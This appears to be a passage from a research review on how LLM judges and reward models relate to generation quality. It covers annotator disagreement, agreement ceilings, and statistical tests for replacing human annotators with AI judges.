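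Each version then judged 200 pairs of stories written by the other family. Because base models can't reliably follow instructions, the researchers ended the prompt just before the answer and compared the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token, rather than asking for a written verdict. They estimated how much these probabilities depended on which story was more predictable, holding length constant.

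Training barely changed the judges' preference for predictable stories. For a typical pair, predictability moved the verdict of OLMo-2's base model by about 2.3 percentage points and that of its final version by about 2.8. Zephyr's final version slightly favored the less predictable story. The estimates are imprecise because there were only ten prompts, and a shift of about 5 points is still possible for the pairs that differed most in predictability.

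The judges did change in other ways. When asked which story was more creative, both final versions favored longer stories more strongly than their base models did, and their choices depended more on the order of the stories. They also did worse on a basic check that paired stories with copies whose words were in random order. The base models chose the real story as more creative 95% and 88% of the time, but none of the trained versions did so reliably. Zephyr's first trained version chose the scrambled copy 87% of the time, perhaps because it treated "creative" as meaning "unusual". When asked which story was *better*, every version passed the check.

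This is good evidence that training can affect a model's writing and its judgment differently, but it doesn't show that writing changes more overall. The study measures the two changes in different units, covers only one aspect of taste, and uses small models. It also has no human labels for the main set of stories, so it can't show whether training made the judges better or worse at predicting what people like.

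The result is consistent with the theory behind DPO. The implicit reward model consists of the changes in the probabilities of responses, while this study tested the models by asking them which story was better. The DPO loss doesn't train a model to answer that question. A generator therefore has at least two ways of evaluating responses, through its probabilities and through its answers when asked, and they can give different results.

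### Aligning a generator with its own verdicts

A judge and a generator can't be aligned just by making them give each answer the same probability. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, use the example of asking a model to name a noble gas. There are seven correct answers, and a good judge should be almost certain that each is correct. But a generator can't give all seven a probability near 100%, because its probabilities have to add up to 100%. It will also name helium far more often than oganesson, because helium is a more common word.

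Their solution is to correct for how common an answer is. They compare its probability when the model is asked for a correct answer with its probability when the model is asked for an incorrect one. In an idealized model, and assuming that word frequency affects both probabilities equally, the ratio between them gives the judge's odds that the answer is correct. With made-up numbers:

| Answer | Probability when asked for a noble gas | Probability when asked for something else | Ratio |
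|---|---|---|---|
| Helium | 40% | 0.8% | 50 |
| Oganesson | 0.1% | 0.002% | 50 |
| Nitrogen | 2% | 10% | 0.2 |

The generator is 400 times as likely to output "helium" as "oganesson", but the two have equal validity scores after correction. The raw probabilities also rank nitrogen above oganesson, and the correction reverses that order.

Rodriguez and colleagues then train the generator so that its corrected scores rank responses in the same order as its own verdicts, while also using some responses with known labels. A cheaper version of the correction uses the answer's probability without any question. The table shows how often a correct response scored higher than an incorrect one, with the better version of the method for each task:

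| | Before training, raw probability | Before training, corrected | Trained on labeled responses only | Trained with the full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming members of a category (Gemma 2 9B) | 66.9% | 81.2% | 88.1% | 92.5% |
| Python exercises (Gemma 4 31B) | 65.7% | 72.9% | 84.5% | 94.2% |

Much of the apparent disagreement between the two evaluators thus came from word frequency. Training on the model's own verdicts helped beyond what the labeled responses contributed, and the verdicts stayed as accurate as before or improved. However, the choice of correction matters. On an instruction-following test, one version raised Gemma 2's result from 78.2% to 85.1%, while the other lowered it to 60.8%.

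These results measure how well the generator ranks a fixed set of responses, many of which it would never write. Rodriguez and colleagues brought the model's two evaluators closer together, but they don't show that its most probable response, the one a user would probably see, got any better.

### The generation-verification gap

If judging is easier than writing, a model's verdicts could also teach it to write better. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that judging is easier. The project tests AI systems on questions nobody has answered yet, so it uses language models to screen out wrong answers before people review the rest. To test this approach, Nie and colleagues had several models answer 500 hard questions with known answers from Humanity's Last Exam, then judge whether one another's answers were correct. Accuracy rose faster at judging than at answering from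 weaker to stronger models.

The two accuracies aren't directly comparable, though. If a model answers only 20% of the questions correctly, a judge that rejects every answer is right 80% of the time. The trend also doesn't extend to every kind of judging, as Han and Kim's results for the Claude models showed.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines the *generation-verification gap* in terms of response quality, which avoids the problem of comparing two accuracies. A model writes N responses to a prompt, compares them in pairs and selects the one that wins most often. The gap is the average quality of the selected responses minus the average quality of a single response. A positive gap means the model can recognize responses that are better than those it usually writes.

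They tested this on short stories by two Qwen3 models, with GPT-5.2 as the measure of quality. The gap was positive for both models, grew with N, and was larger for the 8-billion-parameter model than for the 4-billion-parameter one.

A larger gap doesn't necessarily mean better judgment. If a model's responses vary in quality along a bell curve, and its ranking scores are equal to quality plus bell-curve noise (up to scale), then

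gap = ρ × σ × m

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, ρ is the correlation between the model's ranking scores and true quality, and m is the average of the highest of N draws from a standard bell curve. For eight responses, m is about 1.42. A model with ρ = 0.8 and σ = 5 points has a gap of 5.7 points, and so does one with ρ = 0.4 and σ = 10. The second model is a much worse judge, but the greater variation in its responses makes up for it. The larger Qwen model may have had better judgment, stories that varied more in quality, or both.

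The formula also means that training the generator can close the gap without changing the judge. If the generator learns to write equally good responses every time, σ falls to zero, and even a perfect judge can't find a better one.

Motwani and colleagues then used the gap for training. A frozen copy of the original 4-billion-parameter model compared the generator's stories in pairs, one criterion at a time, and reinforcement learning rewarded the stories that won most often. Training on a single criterion for longer made the stories worse overall, a form of over-optimization, so they added a new criterion every 100 steps. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories, one from before training and one from after, and preferred the later story 70.5% of the time.

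This experiment is the strongest evidence that a model's judgment can contain useful information missing from its usual writing, because people made the final comparison. However, some of that information came from the researchers, who wrote the criteria. The experiment also doesn't show how well the frozen judge agreed with people on individual pairs. Weak agreement could have been enough to produce this result if the judge's mistakes were mostly random.

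### Testing both abilities on the same models

We still lack a study that uses human judgments as the standard for both writing and judging. Researchers could collect responses from a few dozen models to the same prompts and have one group of annotators compare them in pairs. Those comparisons would show how well each model writes. Each model would then judge a selection of the same pairs, skipping any that contain its own responses, and its agreement with the annotators would show how well it judges. Having several annotators compare each pair would show how much of a judge's apparent error comes from disagreement among people.

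The models should include several of similar size and general ability, so that the correlation doesn't just reflect the difference between strong and weak models. They should also include copies of the same model from different stages of training. For each copy, the researchers could test both the verdicts it gives when asked and its implicit reward, since these may improve at different times.

To find out whether training a model to judge like the annotators also aligns its writing, or the reverse, researchers would also have to train the two abilities separately. They would train one copy of a model only to predict the annotators' choices, and another only to write responses that the annotators prefer. If the first copy also wrote better and the second also judged better, the two tasks would have a lot in common, and developers could often work on them together. If each copy improved only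 at its own task, a high correlation between the two abilities across chatbots would mostly mean that their developers had worked on both.

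## Whether annotator disagreement is error or real difference

When two annotators choose different responses, one of them may have made a mistake, or they may want different things. Developers usually keep the majority label, which treats the disagreement as a mistake. This works well if the disagreement is in fact a mistake, because enough labels can average mistakes away.

If response A is better and each annotator independently picks it 70% of the time, a majority of 25 annotators picks it 98% of the time. But if 70% of people prefer A and 30% prefer B, more labels only measure that split more precisely.

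*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) distinguishes an objective model, in which labels are noisy readings of one correct answer, from a subjective model, in which every label is a valid judgment and labels differ because annotators' judgments differ. Both models can predict the same 70–30 split in labels, so the split alone can't show which model is right. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) points out that the usual way of deciding is circular, because researchers take disagreement as a sign that a task is subjective, then use that subjectivity as a reason to treat the disagreement as real.

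### Four sources of disagreement

| Source | Example | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Slips | An annotator overlooks a false statement or clicks the wrong button | More annotators, or a second look |
| One person's instability over time | An annotator prefers the short answer on Monday and the long one on Thursday | More labels |
| Differences between people | One annotator always wants short answers and another always wants long ones | Nothing, unless people change their minds |
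| Unclear prompts or instructions | Nobody has defined "better", so one annotator judges accuracy and another judges tone | A clearer question |

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, use a similar breakdown. They write an annotator's label as a sum:

label = true value of the item + difficulty of the item + tendency of the annotator + noise on that occasion

In an example from Chew and colleagues, two annotators each check twice whether vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures. One answers "true" both times and the other answers "false" both times. Their disagreement is stable, but it comes from a difference in medical knowledge, and the annotator who answers "false" is wrong. An evaluator therefore shouldn't reproduce every stable difference between annotators. For tasks such as recognizing hate speech, Chew and colleagues have another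 version of the model, in which each annotator can have their own true value.

Asking annotators to review their own labels is one way to find labeling errors. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), annotators explained each label they gave and later judged whether each pair of label and explanation was valid. If annotators reject their own earlier reasoning, the label was probably a mistake.

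### Why people disagree about chat responses

The best-known evidence for real difference comes from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual labels for two preference datasets whose creators had published only merged labels. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the responses in each of about 10,000 pairs. They chose a response or a tie and said whether their preference was slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored both responses in each of about 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point gap between an annotator's two scores as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

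A pair counts as *diverging* if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging. On 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and recorded the likely causes. A pair could have several, so the shares add up to about 160%:

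| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| The model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |

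Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. The "errors" row counts pairs in which a response was wrong or broken, so it doesn't directly measure annotators' mistakes. Some annotators may have missed the problem or considered it minor.

The researchers developed the categories on only 100 pairs from each dataset, and three of them then independently coded 50 more from each. Their agreement (kappa) was only 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, so they often disagreed about why annotators had disagreed. An estimate that 20% of disagreements have a given cause could easily be off by ten percentage points.

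A more basic problem is that a plausible reason to disagree isn't necessarily a lasting preference. In one pair, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the responses were 356 and 53 words long. Annotators with no firm view about length might choose the long answer one day and the short one the next. The researchers would still have recorded "verbosity" as the reason for a split vote, because the difference in length is so obvious. They had only one label from each annotator, so they couldn't rule out this kind of inconsistency.

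### Evaluators that ignore the disagreement

Ordinary reward models failed to reflect annotator disagreement, whatever its cause. Zhang and colleagues trained several from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. They trained one on merged labels to predict HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 scores. Its scores for the two responses in a pair differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.34 when they had significant preferences in both directions, and 0.86 when most called a tie.

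The researchers used AUROC to test whether a model could recognize the pairs of responses that divided annotators most. AUROC is the probability that the model rates a random divided pair as more divisive than a random agreed one, so guessing gives 0.5. Bradley–Terry models, for which a small gap between the two responses' scores counted as the sign of division, scored between 0.44 and 0.49, even when trained on every annotator's label instead of the majority's. A model that predicts a mean and a spread for each response reached 0.62 on MultiPref, and one that predicts the distribution of ratings reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. Both improved on the Bradley–Terry models by about 0.16 and lost little or no accuracy at predicting which response people preferred.

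A detector with an AUROC of 0.65 is weak. Given one example where annotators disagreed and one where they agreed, it ranks the two in the wrong order about a third of the time. But no model could predict purely random slips from the text of the responses, so at least part of the disagreement depends on what the responses contain.

An AI judge named a winner about as often when MultiPref's annotators diverged (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%). Choosing winners on contested requests can penalize systems that handle them cautiously. Zhang and colleagues used their model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a test that relies on AI judges. On 21 of these prompts, the disagreement was about whether to comply or refuse, and the judge always preferred the response that complied. On six ambiguous prompts, one of the systems asked the user to clarify, and that system lost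 five times.

### What repeated labels can show

By asking the same people again, researchers can measure how much of a disagreement comes from instability and how much from lasting differences. Suppose many people compare responses A and B, and 70% choose A. At least three populations could produce this result:

| | Settled difference | Shared uncertainty | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people choose | 70% always choose A and 30% always choose B | Everyone chooses A 70% of the time | 75% choose A nine times in ten, and 25% choose B nine times in ten |
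| Votes for A | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Agreement between two people | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| A person's agreement with their own earlier choice | 100% | 58% | 82% |

Of the three percentages, only people's agreement with their own earlier choice differs between the columns. A formula much like kappa uses this self-agreement to measure the role of stable differences:

share due to stable differences = (self-agreement − agreement between people) / (1 − agreement between people)

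The result is 1 for the settled difference, 0 for the shared uncertainty and (0.82 − 0.58) / 0.42, or 0.57, for the mixture.

Annotators will look more stable than they are if the second label comes soon enough for them to remember the first, and less stable if they have learned something in between. The formula would also count a repeated mistake as a real difference in view, as with the annotator who twice rejected the claim about vitamin D.

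### How stable annotators are

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to each of several questions they had once asked ChatGPT, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten participants returned three days later and repeated a total of 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of them. The rate was 74% for strong preferences (34 of 46) and 59% for slight ones (17 of 29), although this difference could be due to chance in such a small sample.

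Differences between people can't explain any of these changes, because the study compared each person only with themselves. Someone who picks one response 80% of the time would agree with their own earlier choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and two people with that same leaning would agree with each other equally often. The InstructGPT annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so instability on this scale could account for all their disagreement. It probably doesn't, since those annotators had more training and judged different material. Some of the changes in the retest may also have been to "about the same" rather than to the other response. Still, frequent disagreement doesn't prove that annotators have different values.

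In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two datasets with 100-point scales for accidental repetitions, using a measure of text similarity to find nearly equivalent items that the same person had rated. In PRISM, people rate AI responses, and in PluriHarms, they rate how harmful a prompt is. The researchers counted ratings at least 15 points apart as inconsistent, which applied to 136 of 683 cases in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

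The PluriHarms figure overstates how inconsistent people's ratings are. All 673 cases came from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of these pairs one prompt was more harmful than the other. On the three pairs with equivalent prompts, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

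In PRISM, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases with exact repeats and classified 25 as *non-attitudes*, meaning answers from people who had no real opinion, and another 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. But they chose these cases because the ratings were inconsistent, so the shares don't show how common non-attitudes are overall. People can also use a 100-point scale differently from one day to the next without changing their minds about which response is better.

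Noise from inconsistent annotators may not average out. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts as 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half. Excluding the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as evidence that the noise makes ratings more lenient. However, someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so excluding inconsistent annotators might favor strict ones even if lenient ones had equally firm views.

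Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested annotators for a slightly different problem, *choice blindness*, which is the failure to notice that someone has swapped one's choice for the alternative. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of responses and justified half of their choices. Four times per person, the justification page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had selected. Participants failed to object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected. One participant chose an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star, then, after the swap, praised the accuracy of the other response, which said that Lucifer was a planet.

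This is weaker evidence of unstable preferences than it seems. The page showed only one response, without its letter, so participants had to notice the swap from memory. Some who didn't object wrote justifications that fit their original choice, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, either at the time or in a questionnaire afterward. Participants also didn't make the choice a second time. The experiment does suggest that annotators' explanations don't reliably show why they made a choice, which is a problem for any method that uses explanations to tell mistakes from real differences.

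Wu also reversed training labels to test how much this would harm a reward model. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed what the model learned, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. The three-day retest tentatively suggests that unstable labels occur mainly on close calls, where they could therefore be especially harmful. But people who are completely unsure still pick each response half the time, so real instability would do less damage than reversing the label on every close pair.

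In other tasks, each person's ratings are stable, but people still disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and later rated some pairs again with the responses in reverse order. Their average rating changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points. But two annotators were at least two points apart in 16% to 22% of comparisons, and Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.33 and 0.61. Real differences in judgment would produce this pattern, but so would differences in how people use the scale. The result also may not hold for preferences, because the annotators rated only similarity.

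### Experts and crowdworkers

If people's preferences really differ, some of the differences may be between recognizable groups. MultiPref can be used to look for such differences because two of the annotators for each pair were ordinary crowdworkers and two were screened experts. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) studied the 2,885 pairs on which the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts agreed with each other. The two pools gave different labels to 23.6% of these pairs and chose opposite winners in 9.2%. On 246 similar comparisons from MT-Bench, the benchmark's creators and the experts they had recruited gave different labels in 30.5% and chose opposite winners in 8.5%.

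These figures don't prove that the groups want different things, because pools of two people are very noisy. Across all of MultiPref, the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs. If all four annotators came from one population that split 82 to 18 on every pair, with no ties, then when both pools were unanimous, they would still choose opposite winners about 9% of the time. A better test would shuffle the four annotators into random pools many times and check whether the real pools differ more than the shuffled ones.

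Jha also had three AI judges compare the responses, and all three agreed with the crowdworkers' majority more often than with the experts', by about 4 to 7 percentage points. This is some evidence of a systematic difference, though Jha has no confirmed explanation for it. The choice of pool moved the win rates of the six chatbots in MultiPref by about two points without changing their ranking, but Jha estimates that a shift of that size would change the order of a ten-model leaderboard 86% of the time.

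### Contested items and unclear questions

Some items divide almost any group of annotators. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took 100 texts from each of 14 political-science studies. The three researchers, all PhD students, and 13 language models answered a yes-or-no question about each text, such as whether it was about gun control. In the seven studies with the highest human agreement, the models matched one student's label 89% of the time when the other two students agreed, but 66% when those two disagreed. The models and a group of crowdworkers also disagreed more among themselves on texts that divided the students.

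The same texts cause trouble for both people and models, so individual carelessness can't explain this pattern. But a difficult text can lead to slips, hesitation or different interpretations, so we still don't know which of these caused the disagreement.

In one of the 14 studies, the instructions clearly caused some of the disagreement. Students had to identify texts about an adversary's domestic politics, and their alpha was only 0.27. The students rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, then classified the same texts again. Alpha rose to 0.64, which means that disagreement relative to chance fell by about half. Writing the rules together may have brought the students' views closer, but most of the recent models also agreed more with the students after the rewrite, and the models had only the written instructions.

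Clearer rules don't always produce better labels. If a rule counted every mixed case as "no", annotators following it would agree perfectly on those cases, but "no" might still be wrong. Rephrasing the instructions seems to matter less than adding missing rules. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), ten annotators scored answers under differently worded versions of the same instructions, and the scores from different versions agreed with a kappa of 0.80.

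A user's question can be unclear as well. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, give the example of asking when Malaysia became independent. Malaya became independent in 1957, but the larger federation of Malaysia dates from 1963, so both dates are reasonable answers. The researchers asked 20 Malaysians to judge whether responses to 107 prompts were acceptable, with three responses and three judges per prompt. On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to a majority. Random acceptance at the overall rate of 65% would give about the same result. Even so, the result shows that people who disagree about the best response may still agree that several are good enough.

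Annotators sometimes leave evidence of how they read a text. In HateXplain, three crowdworkers labeled each of 20,148 social-media posts as hateful, offensive or normal and highlighted the words that justified their label. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, found that in 42.6% of the disputed posts in the test set, annotators disagreed only over whether the post was hateful or offensive. When two annotators disagreed like this, the words they highlighted overlapped substantially in 73.1% of cases, and some had highlighted exactly the same words. They had probably noticed the same things and set different thresholds for calling a post hateful. But some of them might use a different threshold the next day, and Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that three labels per post can't separate real differences from noise.

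Even a single expert can give the same passage different labels at different times without either label being wrong. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026), an expert who labeled the same text several times divided it into much the same passages each time but changed their labels, in some places because more than one reading was legitimate.

### How far each explanation goes

Random slips can't be the only cause of annotator disagreement, because models can partly predict it from the text and it clusters on the same items for different groups. Unclear instructions also contribute, since better ones halved the disagreement in the political-science task. It is plausible but unproven that most disagreement about chat responses reflects lasting differences between people. The evidence for this comes from small samples of response pairs, where researchers judged why people had disagreed.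 In the one small retest of chat preferences, people did not repeat their choice about a third of the time.

Researchers could separate the sources of disagreement by having 20 people compare the same 200 pairs twice, two weeks apart. This would take 8,000 labels, fewer than the roughly 42,000 in MultiPref. The self-agreement formula would then give the share of disagreement that comes from stable differences between people, including stable mistakes.

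To identify mistakes, the researchers could show annotators any factual errors in the responses after the second round and let them revise their choices. They could also give a separate group of annotators clearer versions of the ambiguous prompts and see how much of the disagreement disappears. The differences that remain after both steps would be the best candidates for an evaluator to preserve.

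Developers can get a rough answer about their own data at much lower cost. A developer with several annotators per pair can have each one repeat 30 comparisons a week later, then compare how often annotators agree with themselves and how often they agree with each other. If the two rates are close, most of the disagreement comes from annotators' own inconsistency, and the developer has little reason to build a judge for each user.

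## How much agreement any judge can reach

When annotators disagree, for whatever reason, no judge can match all of them. The *agreement ceiling* is the highest rate at which any judge could agree with human labels. A developer whose judge matches people 70% of the time needs to know the ceiling, because the judge is poor if the ceiling is 95% and almost perfect if it is 72%.

A judge can agree with human annotators more often than two annotators agree with each other, so the agreement rate between annotators is not an upper limit on how often a judge can agree with them.

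### The ceiling for two-way choices

Suppose a share p of people prefer response A to response B. Two randomly chosen annotators agree if both choose A or both choose B:

agreement between two people = p² + (1 − p)²

A judge that knows nothing about the individual annotator can do no better than to give the more popular answer every time:

best judge's agreement with one person = the larger of p and 1 − p

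If p, the chance that a person sides with the majority, is 0.8, two people agree 68% of the time, while the best judge agrees with a person 80% of the time. The judge can do this without being wiser than people, because it only has to side with the majority every time, while either of two people might side with the minority.

Majority labels raise the ceiling further, because a majority is more likely than a single annotator to choose the popular answer:

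| Share preferring A | Two people | Best judge and one person | Best judge and the majority of three | Best judge and the majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| 70% | 58% | 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% |
| 80% | 68% | 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| 90% | 82% | 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% |

These figures are arithmetic on assumed splits, not measurements, and they assume that annotators choose independently.

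A judge therefore has an easier target when it is compared with a majority label while people are compared with one another. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people scored 168 images. Pairs of them gave the same score 57.6% of the time on average, while an AI judge matched the majority 67.9% of the time. But when the judge was compared with each person separately, it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another, or slightly better. Its weighted kappa, which penalizes large differences more than small ones, was between 0.53 and 0.58 with each person, and the people averaged 0.53 with one another.

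An AI judge can also agree with the average human rating more often than two people agree with each other. In *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), two people's ratings of a scientific figure were within one point of each other 71.5% of the time, while an AI system was within one point of the *average* human rating 93.4% of the time. If one person gives a figure a 2 and another gives it a 5, they are three points apart, but a system that answers 3 is half a point from their average. The paper warns that such results don't show superhuman ability.

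### Estimating the ceiling from human agreement

In real data, p varies from item to item, and researchers often know only how often two people agree overall. If this rate is a, the ceiling for agreement with one person lies between

a and (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

The upper limit applies if people divide equally strongly on every item. The lower limit applies if they are unanimous on some items and evenly divided on the rest. For example, all three of these datasets would show 76% agreement between people:

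| How people divide | Agreement between two people | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| About 86 to 14 on every item | 76% | 86% |
| Unanimous on half, 60 to 40 on the other half | 76% | 80% |
| Unanimous on 52%, evenly on the other 48% | 76% | 76% |

A judge that agrees with people 79% of the time would be well below the ceiling in the first dataset and just below it in the second. In the third, the ceiling is lower than 79%, so a judge could only score that high by luck.

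By the same calculation, the ceiling in the MT-Bench study was somewhere between 81% and 89%, since two people agreed on 81% of first questions with ties excluded. GPT-4's 85% was higher than the human rate, but a judge with no special insight could reach 85% by siding with the majority.

When questions have correct answers, agreement can sometimes show that a model is more accurate than people. If annotators label independently and agree 68% of the time, their average accuracy can't be higher than √0.68, or 82%. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves that a model's accuracy is at least as high as its agreement with the human labels, provided that where the human label is wrong, the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. So if a judge met this condition and matched the majority label 90% of the time, it would be more accurate than the average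 annotator. But the condition fails if the judge shares people's misconceptions, and researchers can't check this without knowing the correct answers.

### Ceilings for ratings

A judge's correlation with the average human rating has a ceiling too. Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, compare their models with two human benchmarks:

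- The *leave-one-out correlation* compares each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's, then averages the results. It shows how well a typical person does.
- The square root of the *intraclass correlation* for averaged ratings estimates how well a perfect judge would do. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in average ratings that comes from differences between the items rather than between raters.

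Only the second is a ceiling. A good judge can exceed one person's correlation with the group, even when that correlation is measured exactly, because one person's ratings contain mistakes and quirks that the judge's ratings need not share. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, a 2024 comparison of judges on 20 datasets, treated this correlation as an upper bound for models, though it noted that models might exceed the bound because it was only an estimate.

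A single rater's agreement with the consensus can be far below what a perfect scorer could reach. Uehara (2026), in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, used 140 recordings of people speaking English as a second language, which about 80 trained raters had scored for fluency. A single rater's scores correlated with the consensus at 0.62 on average, while a perfect scorer could reach about 0.99, because averaging 80 ratings removes nearly all of the considerable noise in each one.

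The calculation starts from the reliability of one rater, r, which is the share of the variation in that person's ratings that reflects the items. The average of k raters then has a reliability of

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The ceiling is the square root of this number. Uehara found an r of 0.371 for fluency. Applying the formula to smaller groups of the same raters gives:

| Ratings averaged per recording | Perfect scorer's correlation with the average | Another typical rater's correlation with the average |
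|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| 80 | 0.99 | 0.60 |

A correlation of 0.75 would be close to the limit with three raters per recording, but far below it with 80. Correlations from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the studies report the number of raters and how reliable each one was.

Uehara's automated scorer combined measures of speech timing with a language model's judgment and reached 0.82. This is well above 0.62, but the median rater reached 0.73, and 19% of raters agreed with the consensus better than the scorer did. The claim that the scorer beat the "single-human ceiling" therefore means that it beat an average person, not that it was close to the best possible result.

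Ceilings can also differ within one dataset. Wan and colleagues asked people how strongly they associated physical descriptions, such as "a defined jawline", with women, men and non-binary people. The ratings were most reliable for women and least reliable for non-binary people. A model that judged all three equally well would still get a lower correlation for non-binary people, so each result should be compared with its own ceiling.

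### Why a few annotators make the ceiling look too high

The share of annotators who gave an item's most common label overestimates the ceiling when there are only a few annotators, because the same labels are used both to pick the most popular answer and to measure how popular it is. Suppose people are evenly divided between A and B, so the true ceiling is 50%. Among three annotators, at least two always agree, so the estimate for each item is either 67% or 100%, and it averages 75%. With five annotators, the average is still 69%.

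In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, Inoshita (2026) studied how much this matters in GoEmotions, a collection of online comments labeled for emotion by an average of 3.4 people each. Inoshita corrected for the small number of labels in several ways. One uses patterns from the whole dataset, such as which emotions people often confuse, to improve the estimate for each comment.

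With seven emotion categories, estimates of the highest attainable accuracy ranged from 61% to 74%, depending on the method. Removing the estimated effect of careless labels raised the upper figure to 80%. Inoshita also estimated the share of an existing model's errors that was unavoidable, and got results from 38% to 103%. A share above 100% is impossible, since it would mean the model was more accurate than the best possible model. The only claim that held under all the methods was that at least about a third of the model's errors were unavoidable.

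The rate at which two people agree doesn't have this bias, so for two-way choices it is safer to calculate the ceiling's range from that rate. Narrowing the range can take more than three annotators per item. In the first two datasets with 76% agreement, for instance, three annotators would be unanimous on 64% of items in both. With four annotators, the rates would be 55% and 58%, but researchers would need many items to be sure that the difference wasn't chance.

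### Tests for replacing an annotator

Many developers want to know whether a judge can do the job of one of their annotators, and several statistical tests now address this question. These developers don't need to know the highest agreement any judge can reach.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed a test that requires at least three annotators and between 50 and 100 items. It leaves out one annotator at a time and asks whether the judge or that annotator better matches the others:

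1. For each item, calculate what share of the other annotators chose the judge's label, and what share chose the left-out annotator's label.
2. Count how often the judge's share is at least as high as the annotator's. This is the judge's *advantage probability*. Then count how often the annotator's share is at least as high as the judge's. Ties count for both.
3. Subtract an allowance from the annotator's figure, because human labels cost more, and use a t-test to check whether the judge's figure is significantly higher than the result.
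4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests.
5. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

Suppose the judge and two annotators choose A, and the left-out annotator chooses B. The judge matches both of the other annotators and the left-out annotator matches neither, so the judge wins that item. If the other two had split between A and B, the item would be a tie.

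Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six language models and four prompting methods. On nine datasets, at least one combination of model and prompting method passed. They also recommend comparing judges by their average advantage probability, but ties raise this number, so it should be compared with a human baseline. If 80% of people prefer A on every item and there are three annotators, the best possible judge has an advantage probability of 99%, but an additional ordinary person would have 89%.

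The test works only if the same annotators label every item, which is often impractical. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement by comparing panels rather than individuals. It repeatedly draws a random set of items and a few human labels for each one. It measures agreement among the labels using Krippendorff's alpha, then replaces one human label per item with the judge's and calculates alpha again. The judge passes if, in at least 95% of the draws, the replacement increases disagreement by less than a set margin, normally 10%. For example, if the human panel has an alpha of 0.6, its disagreement is 0.4, so alpha must fall by less than 0.04.

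Omar and colleagues tested 18 judges on 20 datasets. With the standard prompt, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, or 35%. With the best of five prompting methods for each combination, they passed in 95, or 47%. Success depended mainly on the task. These results aren't comparable with the more encouraging 2025 figure, which counts the datasets on which at least one judge passed.

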